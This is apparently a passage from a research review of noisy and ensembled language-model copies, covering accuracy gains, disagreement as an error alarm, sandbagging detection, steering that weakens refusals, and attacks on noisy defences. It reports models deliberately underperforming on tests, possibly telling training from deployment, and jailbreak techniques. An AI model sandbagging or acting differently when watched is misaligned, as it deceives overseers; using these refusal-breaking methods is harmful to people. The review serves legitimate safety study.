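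The USPTO results show how selecting for average accuracy can go wrong. Under the original conditions, weight noise and logit noise both scored 31.9% on all three Qwen models, exactly the score a program would get by always naming the most common reaction class. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this counts as a gain of more than 25 points over the base model's 6.3%. But a classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong on every reaction in the other nine classes, and its copies would agree unanimously on each of those wrong answers.

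OLMo-3-7B-Instruct shows a milder version of the problem. In the table, logit noise scores higher than weight noise on USPTO, 42.7% to 39.4%. When every class counts equally, it scores lower, 26.7% to 29.7%, because the model predicts the most common class more often under logit noise.

Dufour and colleagues directly measured accuracy on the worst-served group, but only for image classifiers. They tested DINOv3, a 6.7-billion-parameter vision model, on satellite images from different regions and on Waterbirds, a bird image dataset.

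| Method | Gain in the worst region (base 35.1%) | Gain in the worst bird group (base 78.9%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight noise | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Logit noise | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Fixed correction for class frequencies | 3.7 | 5.0 |

The fixed correction compares how often each class occurs in labelled examples with how often the model predicts it, then adjusts the scores to match, without noise or voting. It accounts for all of the gain from logit noise on the birds and more than half of it on the satellite pictures. Weight noise did little for the groups that needed help most.

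### Better-shaped noise

RandOpt adds noise of the same scale to every weight, although some parts of a network are more sensitive than others. In September 2026, Yoshihara and Hamade proposed Modular Norm RandOpt, which adjusts the noise to each part. For a weight table p, they draw Gaussian noise Z and add

R · Z / (s_p ‖Z‖),

where R sets the overall strength and s_p depends on the table's role in the network and its measured sensitivity. For most tables, ‖Z‖ is the spectral norm of the noise matrix. Selection and voting stay the same.

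With 100 copies tried and 25 voting, their method beat RandOpt in 14 of 21 combinations of model and task and tied in one. It did worse on ROCStories and, with the smaller models, on MBPP. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, it did better after trying 25 copies than RandOpt did after trying 300.

When all 25 copies voted, without any selection, they scored 3.1 points higher than 25 copies that RandOpt had selected from 300. On this task, a larger search added little to the vote's accuracy, which was 74.2% with 100 copies tried and 74.5% with 3,000. The best single copy of the 3,000 scored 64.4%, about ten points below the vote.

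Yoshihara and Hamade compare their method with RandOpt and three iterative search methods, but not with a vote over ordinary samples. For the same model and task, Dufour and colleagues report 79.2% accuracy for a vote over 50 samples. This result shows that the missing comparison matters, but it doesn't settle which method is better, because the two experiments used different numbers of voters and somewhat different conditions.

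### Replacing the vote with one model

A vote of 50 copies takes 50 times as much compute to run as a single model. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried to combine the useful changes in one set of weights. Their method, CoRP, scores 500 perturbed copies and averages the noise in the best of them, weighting higher-scoring copies more heavily. It then recalculates the average, giving more weight to copies whose noise points in a similar direction to the first average. CoRP tests the resulting change on a separate set of questions and keeps the current model unless the gain is reliable. If it is, the search can start again from the new model.

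Across the 25 combinations of model and task, CoRP's accuracy averaged 50.0%, compared with 41.9% for the base models and 56.3% for the vote of 50 copies. CoRP achieved 56% of the vote's gain with one answer per question, and its search used about 15% as much compute as RandOpt's.

Zhang and colleagues also split the best copies into random halves to check whether both halves pointed the same way. The average direction was reproducible in only ten of the 25 cases, but a small set of shared directions was reproducible in all 25. This seems to conflict with the finding that selected noise vectors are no more alike than random ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that comparing vectors in pairs cannot reveal shared structure, because any two random directions among billions of weights are almost at right angles.

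Gan and Isola also used a more conventional method, which scored higher than CoRP on the tasks where both have results. They had the 50 selected copies write solutions to training problems, then trained the base model on those solutions. On GSM8K, this raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 79.8% to 84.3%, compared with 87.1% for the vote and 82.3% for CoRP. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the trained version scored 74.9%, the vote 76.4% and CoRP 70.1%. An operator who mainly wants higher accuracy on one task can therefore get most of the benefit without voting.

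### Questions lost and tasks left out

A higher average can hide questions that the base model answered correctly and the vote gets wrong. Two of these four papers count such losses. In Gan and Isola's breakdown for GSM8K, the vote lost 0.7% of the questions, or about nine out of 1,319, and repaired more than 400. Zhang and colleagues counted gains and losses on Countdown, GSM8K and OlympiadBench. The best single copies lost noticeable numbers of questions, especially on Countdown and OlympiadBench, and the vote could outvote many of those losses. CoRP has no vote to fall back on, so it ranks candidate models by

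(questions gained − λ × questions lost) / (questions asked),

where a larger λ makes losses count for more.

A loss of 0.7% is small compared with a gain of 31%, but it would be serious for refusals. If a model complied with 0.1% of harmful requests and voting made it comply with another 0.7%, it would comply eight times as often.

Yoshihara and Hamade come closest to the prompt-by-prompt count that ensemble theory calls for, though they tested arithmetic instead of harmful requests. For each GSM8K question, they counted how many of ten selected copies answered correctly. Compared with RandOpt, their noise left fewer questions that no copy answered correctly and more that five to nine copies did. This shift accounts for 2.2 points of a 2.6-point gain.

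None of the four papers reports in its main results how a team selected on one task votes on another. Gan and Isola found that single copies that gain on one task often lose on others. If a copy's rank in arithmetic is unrelated to its refusals, a team selected for arithmetic will refuse like a team of random copies, and the vote can remove scattered failures. If the changes that help with arithmetic also weaken refusals, selection will favour copies that share this weakness, and the vote will preserve it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their acceptance test covers only the target task and suggest extending it to protect unrelated abilities.

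The experiments show that voting can raise average accuracy on questions with checkable answers, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. None of the seven tasks includes a harmful request, so the experiments don't test how voting affects refusals.

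## Detection experiments: disagreement among noisy copies as a warning

A majority vote discards the losing votes, but they carry information. If seven copies answer 3 to the robe question and three answer 4, an operator can return 3 and still ask a person to check it. Several groups have tested whether such splits reveal hallucinations, which are plausible but wrong answers.

### Answer entropy

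Liu and colleagues start from the idea that training data never fully determine a model's weights, so many slightly different models would fit the same data about as well. If these plausible models disagree about an answer, the data probably did not determine it. Statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty, as distinct from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data themselves, for example when a question has several acceptable answers. Retraining a language model many times takes far too much computation, so Liu and colleagues treat adding noise to the upper layers as a less demanding way to sample plausible models. This substitute is rough, since image classifiers sampled around one solution agree much more than separately trained ones do.

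They draw ten noisy answers to each question and compute the answer entropy

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of the ten that give a particular answer. (Liu and colleagues' own worked example uses base-10 logarithms, which only changes the scale.)

| Split of ten votes | Entropy | Vote margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 0 | 100 points |
| 7–3 | 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88 | 40 points |
| 5–5 | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 | 0 points |
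| 7–1–1–1 | 0.36 + 3 × 0.33 = 1.36 | 60 points |

Entropy rises with both the number of different answers and the size of the minority. The last split therefore has higher entropy than a tie, even though the vote is decisive.

The operator flags a question when its entropy exceeds a threshold. Researchers usually score such alarms by AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen question the vote got wrong has higher entropy than a randomly chosen question it got right, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect alarm scores 100%.

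### Better at finding errors than at fixing them

Liu and colleagues first tested Llama-2-7B-chat on GSM8K, sampling ten answers per question with and without noise. Noise raised the AUROC for detecting wrong answers by disagreement from 71.56% to 76.14%, which removed 16% of the ranking mistakes. It raised the accuracy of the voted answer only from 23.64% to 24.09%, or about six more right answers out of 1,319, which removed less than 1% of the vote's errors.

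Voting corrects an error only if the right answer becomes the most common one, but disagreement can warn of an error as long as wrong answers are less stable than right ones. If ten copies give six different answers, all wrong, the vote is wrong but the entropy is high. The small gain in accuracy also fits the finding of Dufour and colleagues that a vote over ordinary samples is often about as accurate as one over internally perturbed copies, since both of Liu and colleagues' systems already voted over samples.

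Liu and colleagues then tested six models of up to 13 billion parameters on three datasets, and noise improved the average AUROC in all 18 cases. The gains averaged 4.6 points on GSM8K, 2.0 on CSQA (multiple-choice questions about common sense) and 1.1 on TriviaQA (short factual questions). On GSM8K, noise raised the AUROC of the newer Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 76.5% to 82.7%. They suggest that noise helps more on GSM8K and CSQA because the model reasons in steps on those datasets, and uncertainty accumulates. They tuned the noise for each model and dataset. When they used a single setting for Llama-3.2-3B, its gain on GSM8K fell from 6.2 points to 3.4.

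Noise and sampling flag partly different questions. On GSM8K, the entropies from noise alone and from sampling alone had a correlation of 0.58, so each accounts for only about a third of the variance in the other. Adding noise at temperature 0.8 improved the AUROC, but raising the temperature to 1.0 without noise left it flat.

The noise in these tests is always positive, so it shifts every copy in the same direction as well as making the copies differ. To check whether the shift mattered, Liu and colleagues centred the noise on zero for Llama-3.2-3B on CSQA. The AUROC was 72.3%, compared with 72.8% for positive noise and 70.7% for none, so most of the gain comes from the variation between copies. Dropout, which sets random activations to zero, was more damaging, and dropping 1% of upper-layer outputs cut voted accuracy on CSQA from 70.1% to 67.5%.

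Besides sampling, a model's own probabilities can serve as a baseline, because they also indicate how uncertain it is. On TriviaQA, Liu and colleagues tested predictive entropy, which uses the probabilities of the generated tokens. Without noise, it scored 79.3%, higher than any of the other four measures in the comparison scored with noise. Adding noise raised its score by only 0.6 points.

Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, found even less benefit. They compared two copies of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, one with 8-bit weights and one with weights rounded to fewer bits. On about 4,200 multiple-choice questions, disagreement between the copies had an AUROC of 68.4%, compared with 68.2% for the entropy of the 8-bit copy's answer probabilities, which needs no second copy. Gaussian weight noise of matching size was about as informative as rounding. Asking the 8-bit copy again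 with the answer options shifted by one place worked better, at 73.2%. Too much rounding made the warning worse than guessing, because a 3-bit copy answers almost at random and so disagrees most often when the 8-bit copy is confident.

In this test, the model chooses a letter without writing out any reasoning. Polling copies therefore uses a lot of extra compute to estimate the gap between the top two scores, which the base model already provides. A long calculation has no single gap that covers every step, which may be why noise helps more on GSM8K.

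### Noise that changes behaviour

In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) used weight noise to look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. They reasoned that noise should rarely help a model that is already performing as well as it can, but might disrupt whatever makes a sandbagging model fail.

They added Gaussian noise at 100 strengths, repeated the sweep with five random seeds, and divided the best score by the score without noise. This ratio was 2.44 when a prompt told Mistral-7B to answer school science questions wrongly, and 1.07 with an ordinary prompt. Other researchers had trained two 7-billion-parameter models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. With noise, these models' scores improved threefold and fivefold.

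In another test, Mistral Large read a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at arithmetic. Nobody told it to underperform, but it scored 66.6% on 30 GSM8K problems and sometimes wrote that it was giving a wrong answer on purpose. Two noisy copies scored 100%, and their written reasoning did not mention the note.

The ratio uses the highest score among hundreds of noisy copies, so it can exceed 1 by chance even for an honest model. It reached 1.14 for a normally prompted Llama-3-8B on GSM8K. RandOpt's search also depends on some random copies scoring above the base model.

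A later paper, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), found a much weaker effect in two 70-billion-parameter models that a red team had trained to underperform on certain tasks. The average ratio was 1.094 on the sandbagged tasks and 1.038 on tasks the models performed normally, and results varied widely within each group. Taylor and colleagues concluded that noise could not reliably distinguish sandbagging from a model that simply needed better prompting. In models prompted to underperform, they saw ratios of about 2, similar to those of Tice and colleagues. Noise seems to disrupt prompted underperformance fairly easily, but it may or may not disrupt trained underperformance.

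Noise can therefore shift behaviour in one direction. Here the shift was towards right answers, but training also adds refusal to a capable model, and noise might weaken it in the same way. A majority vote could also hide the shift, because if only two copies of Mistral Large recover fully, the others outvote them.

### Models that recognise the noise

Comparing noisy copies makes most sense if each copy answers as the base model would, apart from random error. If a copy could detect that it was noisy, its answer might depend on that as well as on the question.

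Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, tested this ability in eight models of 8 to 36 billion parameters. They showed a model two sentences, perturbed its activations while it processed one of them, and asked it which one. At suitable perturbation strengths, every model reached about 80% accuracy or more, and most reached 100%. At many of these strengths, the models still answered at least 95% of simple questions about the sentences correctly, so the noise was not just biasing them toward choosing the perturbed sentence.

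When given only one sentence and a yes-or-no question, no model falsely reported a perturbation more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths in the tested range, most models reported Gaussian noise at least 95.9% of the time and dropout at least 66%. Olmo3.1-32B was an exception, as it rarely answered yes even though it located perturbations well.

Naming the type of perturbation was harder. Two Qwen models did better as the perturbation grew stronger. When Qwen3-32B had to choose between "masking" and "jitter", it identified Gaussian noise up to 86.7% of the time. When the options were "dropout" and "noise", it nearly always chose "dropout" and identified noise at most 14.5% of the time. Fornasiere and colleagues tried 50 unrelated pairs of labels to rule out a chance association between the perturbations and particular words, and none produced the same pattern.

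Fornasiere and colleagues worry that a model could use dropout, which some developers apply only in training, to tell training from deployment and behave differently in each. A model could also, in principle, treat noise as a sign that someone is testing it. Their experiments don't show that any model does this. The researchers asked models about the noise directly and did not measure whether recognising it changed their refusals or honesty. They also perturbed one sentence in an otherwise clean prompt, whereas a copy with noisy weights processes everything with the same noise. Still, operators can no longer assume that a model won't detect random noise. They should compare the copies' average behaviour with the base model's before interpreting the copies' agreement.

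### Errors that every copy shares

If all ten copies give the same wrong answer, the entropy is zero and there is no warning. The entropy for such an error can equal that for a right answer but never exceed it. If 80% of right answers are also unanimous, the AUROC for detecting unanimous errors is 40%, which is worse than guessing.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used ordinary sampling to study self-consistent errors, which they define as wrong greedy answers whose meaning is repeated in all 15 samples. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning before computing the entropy, had an AUROC of 82% to 92% on inconsistent errors and 36% to 54% on self-consistent ones. A high overall AUROC can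 therefore come entirely from detecting inconsistent errors.

Other measurements suggest that such errors are common:

- Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked five pairs of models 22,267 factual questions. Models with only basic pretraining gave wrong answers with at least 95% confidence on 0.2% to 0.5% of the questions. Their instruction-tuned versions did so on 2.5% to 9.3%, and 68.4% of those errors came back identically in ten further samples. That is very roughly 2% to 6% of all questions.
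- Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 50 samples per question on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. At least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority was wrong in 48% of those. An operator who trusted 80% agreement would have accepted a wrong answer in more than a third of all cases.
- Among wrong answers to questions where the model did know the right answer, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that 10% to 40% were highly certain, and *HACK* (2025) put the share at 9% to 43%.

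The rate depends heavily on the questions. GPQA is meant to be hard and GPT-4.1 is now an old model, but the problem also appears in newer models. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on questions that rely on a special definition missing from the prompt. Disagreement across ten samples had an AUROC of only 61.6%, and 55.7% when the special term was a common word with a new meaning. On TruthfulQA, which collects popular misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 58% for semantic entropy.

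These studies used sampling or the model's own probabilities, not internal noise. The 0.58 correlation suggests that internal noise would reveal some errors that sampling misses, though probably not the most confident ones. If a wrong answer leads by three times the standard deviation of the noise, each copy repeats it 99.87% of the time, and all ten agree 98.7% of the time. Stronger noise would make the copies disagree more often, but it would do the same for right answers with equally large leads.

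An alarm can use more than the copies' final answers. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) adds noise to the embeddings and measures gradient sensitivity, which is how steeply the model's output responds to small changes. This sensitivity can differ between two questions even if the copies answer each one unanimously. Tan and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to recognise errors from a model's activations. When trained and tested on the same dataset, the probes had an AUROC of 75% to 86% on self-consistent errors. Adding a probe that read a different model's activations raised this to between 81% and 93%.

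A second model helps because it often makes different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. However, training models separately does not guarantee that their mistakes will differ. Ding found that GPT models and the two smaller of three Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

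## Stress tests: what internal noise and steering do to refusals

A majority vote refuses a harmful request only if most copies of the model refuse it. Safety training teaches a model to decline requests it could otherwise answer, and several groups have tested how much internal disturbance these refusals survive. Most refusals survive random disturbances. Whether a vote would restore the rest depends on whether the failures are spread thinly over many requests or concentrated on a few.

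### A thousand random directions

Korznikov and colleagues used JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests, ten in each of ten categories. The unsteered models complied with none of them. The researchers then drew 1,000 random directions, added each one to the activations of a middle layer, and gave all 100 requests to every steered copy. They used greedy decoding, so the copies differed only in the direction added.

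On average, the steered copies of Llama-3.1-8B complied with 4.6% of the requests and those of Qwen2.5-7B with 3.8%. Llama's rate was 13% for fraud and deception but 0.1% for sexual content and for economic harm. The added vectors were large, at three quarters of the average activation length for Llama and half for Qwen. Even so, Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell by less than 1%, so an operator who tested the copies only on general knowledge would not notice that their refusals had weakened.

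Compliance sometimes fell as steering grew stronger. In a separate test with one request, for bomb-making instructions, Llama's compliance rate peaked at 18% when the added vector was twice as long as the average activation. Falcon3-7B's rate peaked at 3% with a vector three quarters as long as the average activation, then fell under stronger steering because its replies became incoherent and the researchers counted those as safe.

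Under identical conditions, steering with feature directions from a sparse autoencoder produced compliance 1 to 4 percentage points more often than steering with random directions. Of 1,000 such features, 817 turned at least one refusal into compliance, and the most effective ones represented harmless concepts such as "brand identity". A feature for Portuguese made Llama answer in Portuguese, as intended, but also made it comply with a request it had refused.

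No single feature broke more than 35 of the 100 refusals. A direction that worked on one category was rarely more likely than average to work on another. This makes it hard to screen out dangerous copies by testing them on a few harmful requests. Voting doesn't require identifying the dangerous copies, as long as they are a minority on each request. Korznikov and colleagues also found that directions with narrow effects can combine into one that weakens refusals much more broadly.

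### Disclaimers and the judge

Another language model, Qwen3-8B, judged the replies in these tests. It was told to ignore disclaimers and to label a reply unsafe only if the reply contained harmful content that carried out the request. The rule about disclaimers mattered because one steered copy began by promising not to write a scam email and then wrote one, while others presented the instructions they gave as fiction. Software that searches for refusal phrases could count the scam email as a refusal, and a vote on the opening tokens, like that of Hase and colleagues, could make the same mistake.

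People reviewed 100 of Llama's replies that the judge had labelled unsafe, one for each request. Six were harmless, so the judge's precision was 94%, though with a sample this small the true figure could plausibly be between about 87% and 98%. Precision doesn't measure how many harmful replies the judge missed. If the judge caught only 80% of harmful replies, Llama's true compliance rate would be about 5.4% instead of 4.6%.

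The review also shows that few refusals are completely secure. Korznikov and colleagues found an apparently harmful reply to each of the 100 requests, and the reviewers confirmed that 94 of these replies were harmful. Steering in some random direction therefore overcame at least 94 of the refusals.

### How many requests a vote could lose

The factor-of-two bound from ensemble theory limits how many requests a majority vote could get wrong. Llama's average compliance rate across copies is 4.6%, so at most nine of the 100 requests can have half or more of their copies comply, and a very large vote could get only those wrong. For Qwen, the limit is seven.

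The category averages lower the limit for Llama to eight requests. Compliance on fraud requests averages 13%, so at most two of the ten can have at least half their copies comply. The other nine categories together can contain at most six more. For sexual content and economic harm, the averages are so low that no request can have more than about 1% of its copies comply.

By the judge's labels, a large vote would thus restore at least 92 of Llama's 100 refusals, and possibly all of them. The table gives some invented distributions with the same 4.6% average and, for each, the share of requests on which a vote would comply if each copy had its own random direction.

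| Share of copies complying | Vote of 11 copies | Very large vote |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% on every request | Almost 0 | 0 |
| 20% on 23 requests, none on the rest | 0.3% | 0 |
| 90% on 5 requests, almost none on the rest | 5.0% | 5% |
| 51% on 9 requests, almost none on the rest | 4.7% | 9% |

Voting nearly eliminates the failures in the first two cases. In the last two, it does slightly worse than the average copy, and adding copies can make it even worse.

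Korznikov and colleagues report results by category and by direction, but not the share of directions that break each refusal. Without those shares, we can't tell whether failures are spread evenly across requests or concentrated in a few. The counts by direction fit either case. For Llama, 387 of the 1,000 random directions broke at least five refusals. If failures were independent across requests, we would expect about 490 with a 4.6% share for every request, or about 530 with shares just over one half for nine requests and zero for the rest. The lower observed number suggests that some directions break many refusals and most break few, which could happen under either distribution.

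Grouping the existing labels by request could answer the question. The experiment produced 1,000 replies per request for each model, enough to measure each share to within about three percentage points. Nobody appears to have published such a count, or the refusal rate of an actual vote over steered copies.

The base model complied with none of these 100 plain requests, so at best the vote would bring compliance back to zero. A vote can improve on the base model only on requests that the base model complies with, which may include disguised ones.

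### Directions and their opposites

There is reason to expect the vote to do well when the disturbance is small, because a large vote over small, symmetric noise returns the base model's answer to a two-way choice, and for these requests that answer is a refusal. This argument assumes that if one direction pushes the model towards compliance, the opposite direction pushes it equally hard towards refusal, so at most one of the two can break a given refusal.

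A majority vote can fail to refuse a request only if some directions and their opposites both break the refusal. The large vectors in these experiments may well do this. Korznikov and colleagues compared the 30 most harmful features with the refusal direction, a direction in the activations that other researchers have used to switch refusals on and off. The average cosine similarity was 0.027, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. They conclude that steering disrupts the process that produces a refusal, instead of simply subtracting from a refusal that has already formed. Steering in the opposite direction could also disrupt that process. Testing each random direction and its opposite would show how often both break the refusal.

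A similar question arises for noise in the weights. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, define a robustness gap as

(average loss on safety examples with noise in the weights) − (loss without noise).

The loss measures how far the model departs from the behaviour that safety training rewards, and the gap is the average loss with noise minus the loss without it. If the loss changed in proportion to the noise, opposite perturbations would cancel and the gap would be zero. Suppose the loss is 1.0 without noise, 1.6 with one perturbation and 0.8 with the opposite one. The average with noise is 1.2, so the gap is 0.2 and noise makes the model's behaviour worse on average. The gap alone does not predict the majority vote, because a few copies that fail badly can make it positive while most copies still refuse.

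Liu, Wu and colleagues report that simple noise in the weights or activations can substantially weaken refusals, and so can quantization, which rounds the weights to save memory. To counter this, they train the model further by applying a random perturbation and its opposite, measuring the loss for both, and moving the weights towards whichever gave the lower loss, by an amount proportional to the difference. A few such steps after ordinary safety training made refusals more robust. This is useful to an operator planning a vote because it improves the individual copies, which voting cannot do. But the training targets an average, so it could reduce the gap while leaving refusals of a handful of requests easy to weaken.

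### Noise in different layers

An operator might hope to get more independent votes by disturbing a different layer in each copy. Layers do differ in sensitivity. Korznikov and colleagues found that random steering in Llama-3.1-8B broke refusals most often at layer 16, halfway through the network, and much less often in late layers. Liu, Wu and colleagues cite Shahani and Scheutz's (2025) study of Gaussian noise in activations when explaining how such perturbations weaken refusals. They measure each layer's sensitivity by adding noise to that layer alone, and concentrate their extra training on the most sensitive layers.

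Suppose that 11 copies each have noise in a different layer, and that noise can break the refusal of a certain request only in four middle layers. Even if all four of those copies comply, the other seven refuse, so the majority vote is still a refusal. Those seven refuse because noise in their layers barely affects the refusal. They vote much as the base model would, so the benefit doesn't quite come from combining independent votes.

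Gu and colleagues (2026) found some inputs that were vulnerable across all layers. If noise in each layer gave the same chance of compliance with such a request, spreading the noise across layers would work no better for the vote than putting it all in one layer. Layers can differ in their average sensitivity and still fail together on these inputs, so an operator would need to compare the layers request by request.

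### The safety basin and RandOpt

Perturb-select-vote usually adds noise to the weights, where small amounts seem to do little harm to refusals. According to *HarmRLVR* (2025), Peng and colleagues found in 2024 that small random changes to the weights of a well-aligned model leave its safety intact, but that safety deteriorates sharply once the changes exceed a certain size. They call the safe region around the trained weights a safety basin.

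This picture is compatible with the fragility that Liu, Wu and colleagues describe, because the two outcomes can occur at different amounts of noise. It also suggests that voting may be useful only over a narrow range of noise scales. In a model with billions of weights, random perturbations at a given noise scale all have almost the same length. If the edge of the basin were equally far in every direction, all the copies would reach it at about the same noise scale. Below that scale, nearly every copy would refuse and the vote would add nothing. Far enough above it, most copies might comply, and the majority answer would then be a compliant one.

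How far a model's weights can move before it becomes unsafe depends on the direction. *AsFT* (2025) compares two directions in weight space. One runs from the weights before safety training to the weights after it, and the other is a harmful direction nearly perpendicular to it. The model stays safe over a much longer distance along the first than along the second. Unselected random noise has little component along any particular harmful direction.

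Selection might change this, since Zhang and colleagues found that the copies that score best on a task share some directions. If one of those directions weakens refusals, the selected copies would be more likely to fail together than random ones. No published work appears to measure refusals in RandOpt-style ensembles, and an operator can't infer how such an ensemble handles harmful requests from the basin or the gains in arithmetic. A direct test would give the same harmful requests to the base model, the selected copies and an equal number of unselected copies, then count how many copies comply with each request. Comparing the selected and unselected copies would separate the effect of selection from the effect of noise.

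### Ordinary steering vectors that weaken refusals

Operators sometimes steer a model to change its tone or the format of its answers. If all copies use the same steering vector, they also share any damage it does to refusals.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and self-awareness. They made each vector by subtracting the model's activations on answers that don't show the trait from those on answers that do, and averaging the differences over many examples. They tested six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on the JailbreakBench requests.

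On plain requests, steering usually changed the share of unsafe replies by less than 15 percentage points. The researchers also tried two simple attacks, one that forbids apologies and disclaimers and another that makes the model begin with a set sentence. Under these attacks, steering raised the attack success rate by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50, depending on the trait. In one of the worst cases, the self-awareness vector alone raised the share of unsafe replies from 4% to 42% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and adding a simple attack brought it to 80%.

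The direction of the vector explained much of this variation. Attacks succeeded more often when the vector pointed partly against the refusal direction, and less often when it pointed partly along it. In the five models with at least 7 billion parameters, the correlation between the vector's alignment with the refusal direction and the effect of steering was between −0.92 and −0.95 for the set-sentence attack. The smallest model showed no clear relationship. When Li and colleagues removed each vector's component along the refusal direction, steering had less effect on the attack success rate.

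The same overlap with the refusal direction had a greater effect in larger Qwen models. According to the line fitted for the 32-billion-parameter model, a steering vector with a cosine similarity of −0.1 to that direction raises the attack success rate by about 19 points more per unit of steering strength than an orthogonal vector does. For Llama-2-7B, the difference is about 4 points.

These results are consistent with the near-zero overlap that Korznikov and colleagues found for their most harmful features. Trait vectors can overlap with the refusal direction because the model represents some traits in ways related to refusal, whereas random vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular to that direction. An operator can therefore screen for one cause of weakened refusals by measuring the overlap, but a vector that passes this check may still do harm in another way.

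In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied steering that a developer might use in a product. They paired each of 100 harmless instructions with the opening of a reply that refused and the opening of one that complied, and used these pairs to extract a vector that made the model more willing to help. A second vector, extracted from 400 formatting examples, encouraged answers in JSON, a standard format for structured data. Both vectors worked as intended on three models. For Gemma-7B, the first cut refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the second raised the share of valid JSON from 69% to 81%.

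Both also made the models less safe on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. In some cases, automated attacks that repeatedly rewrite the request succeeded against steered models nearly 99% of the time, even though the attackers could not see or change the steering. The formatting vector's effect is more surprising than that of the other vector, which was designed to discourage refusals and also discouraged justified ones. Xiong and colleagues attribute the loss of safety to the first few tokens of the reply. Steering makes the model less likely to open with a refusal, and once it has started to answer as if the request were harmless, it tends to continue.

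A vote over noisy copies would not correct a shift of this kind. Suppose that, for some request, the model favours refusal by two standard deviations of the noise. Each noisy copy then complies 2.3% of the time, and a vote of 11 almost always refuses. Now suppose the operator adds a formatting vector to every copy, and it shifts each one three standard deviations towards compliance. Each copy then complies 84% of the time, and the vote complies 99.6% of the time. The unperturbed model with the same vector would comply too, so the operator has to test the steered model for weakened refusals before making copies.

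## Attack experiments: noisy and ensembled defences against jailbreaks

Random noise and steering vectors can accidentally make a model comply with some requests it would otherwise refuse. An attacker deliberately searches for inputs on which the defence fails, and may know how the defence works. Much of the evidence on how well noisy defences resist attackers comes from image classifiers, where researchers have been building and breaking such defences since at least 2017.

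### Noise layers in an image classifier

*Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) introduced Random Self-Ensemble, the closest precursor to voting over perturbed copies. The method inserts a layer of Gaussian noise before each convolution layer (a layer that scans an image for local patterns), so each run of the network behaves like a different perturbed copy. It averages each label's probability over several runs and returns the label with the highest average.

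They tested 50 copies on CIFAR-10 with an attack that accounts for the randomness and looks for the smallest alteration that changes the label. At a moderate attack strength, robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) was 86.1% with the defence and 8.9% without it. At the highest strength they compared, it was 34.8% with the defence and 2.2% without it.

Against weaker attacks, pooling 50 noisy copies was about 8 percentage points more accurate than using one, but it was less accurate once the alterations averaged more than 0.93 in length. Liu, Cheng and colleagues suspect that a strong attack fools most copies, so the pooled answer is reliably wrong, while a single random copy is sometimes right. Ensemble theory predicts the same reversal on any input where most copies fail.

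The network also needed training with the noise in place. When the researchers added noise only at test time, accuracy fell to about 20% even without an attack. They show that for small noise of standard deviation σ,

average loss with noise ≈ loss without noise + (σ²/2) × curvature,

where curvature measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the noise varies. Training with noise therefore favours networks whose loss bends little. They describe this as a limit on how steep the loss can be, which isn't quite the same, since a straight slope has no curvature however steep it is. Either way, some of the protection may come from the training, which copies of an ordinary language model lack.

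### Attackers who average over the noise

Many attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the picture increases the error fastest. Noise changes the gradient on every run, so an attack that relies on one run changes the picture in the wrong direction. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that such noise often hides a network's weaknesses without removing them.

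An attacker who can run the network many times can average out most of the noise, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. Averaging over 100 independent runs cuts the random error to a tenth of that from a single run. The attacker needs to know how the noise is distributed, but not which values the system will draw. Any defence that pools copies has this weakness, because the attacker can find what would change the pooled answer by averaging over the same noise that the operator averages over to make it stable.

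Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences without proofs that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. Two of the broken defences were random:

- Stochastic activation pruning sets randomly chosen activations to zero. Its designers had tested it only against an attack that takes a single step. Averaging cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% when each pixel value could change by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.
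- The other defence randomly resizes and pads the picture. The designers' own strongest attack left it with 32.8% accuracy, and they called a broader attack computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried one out and cut accuracy to 0.0%.

A vote would not have protected either random resizing or activation pruning. In a stricter test, an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten of ten random draws. Accuracy was still 0.0% for random resizing and below 10% for activation pruning. To fool ten draws in a row even half the time, a picture has to fool each draw 93% of the time, so these pictures fooled nearly every copy the noise could produce.

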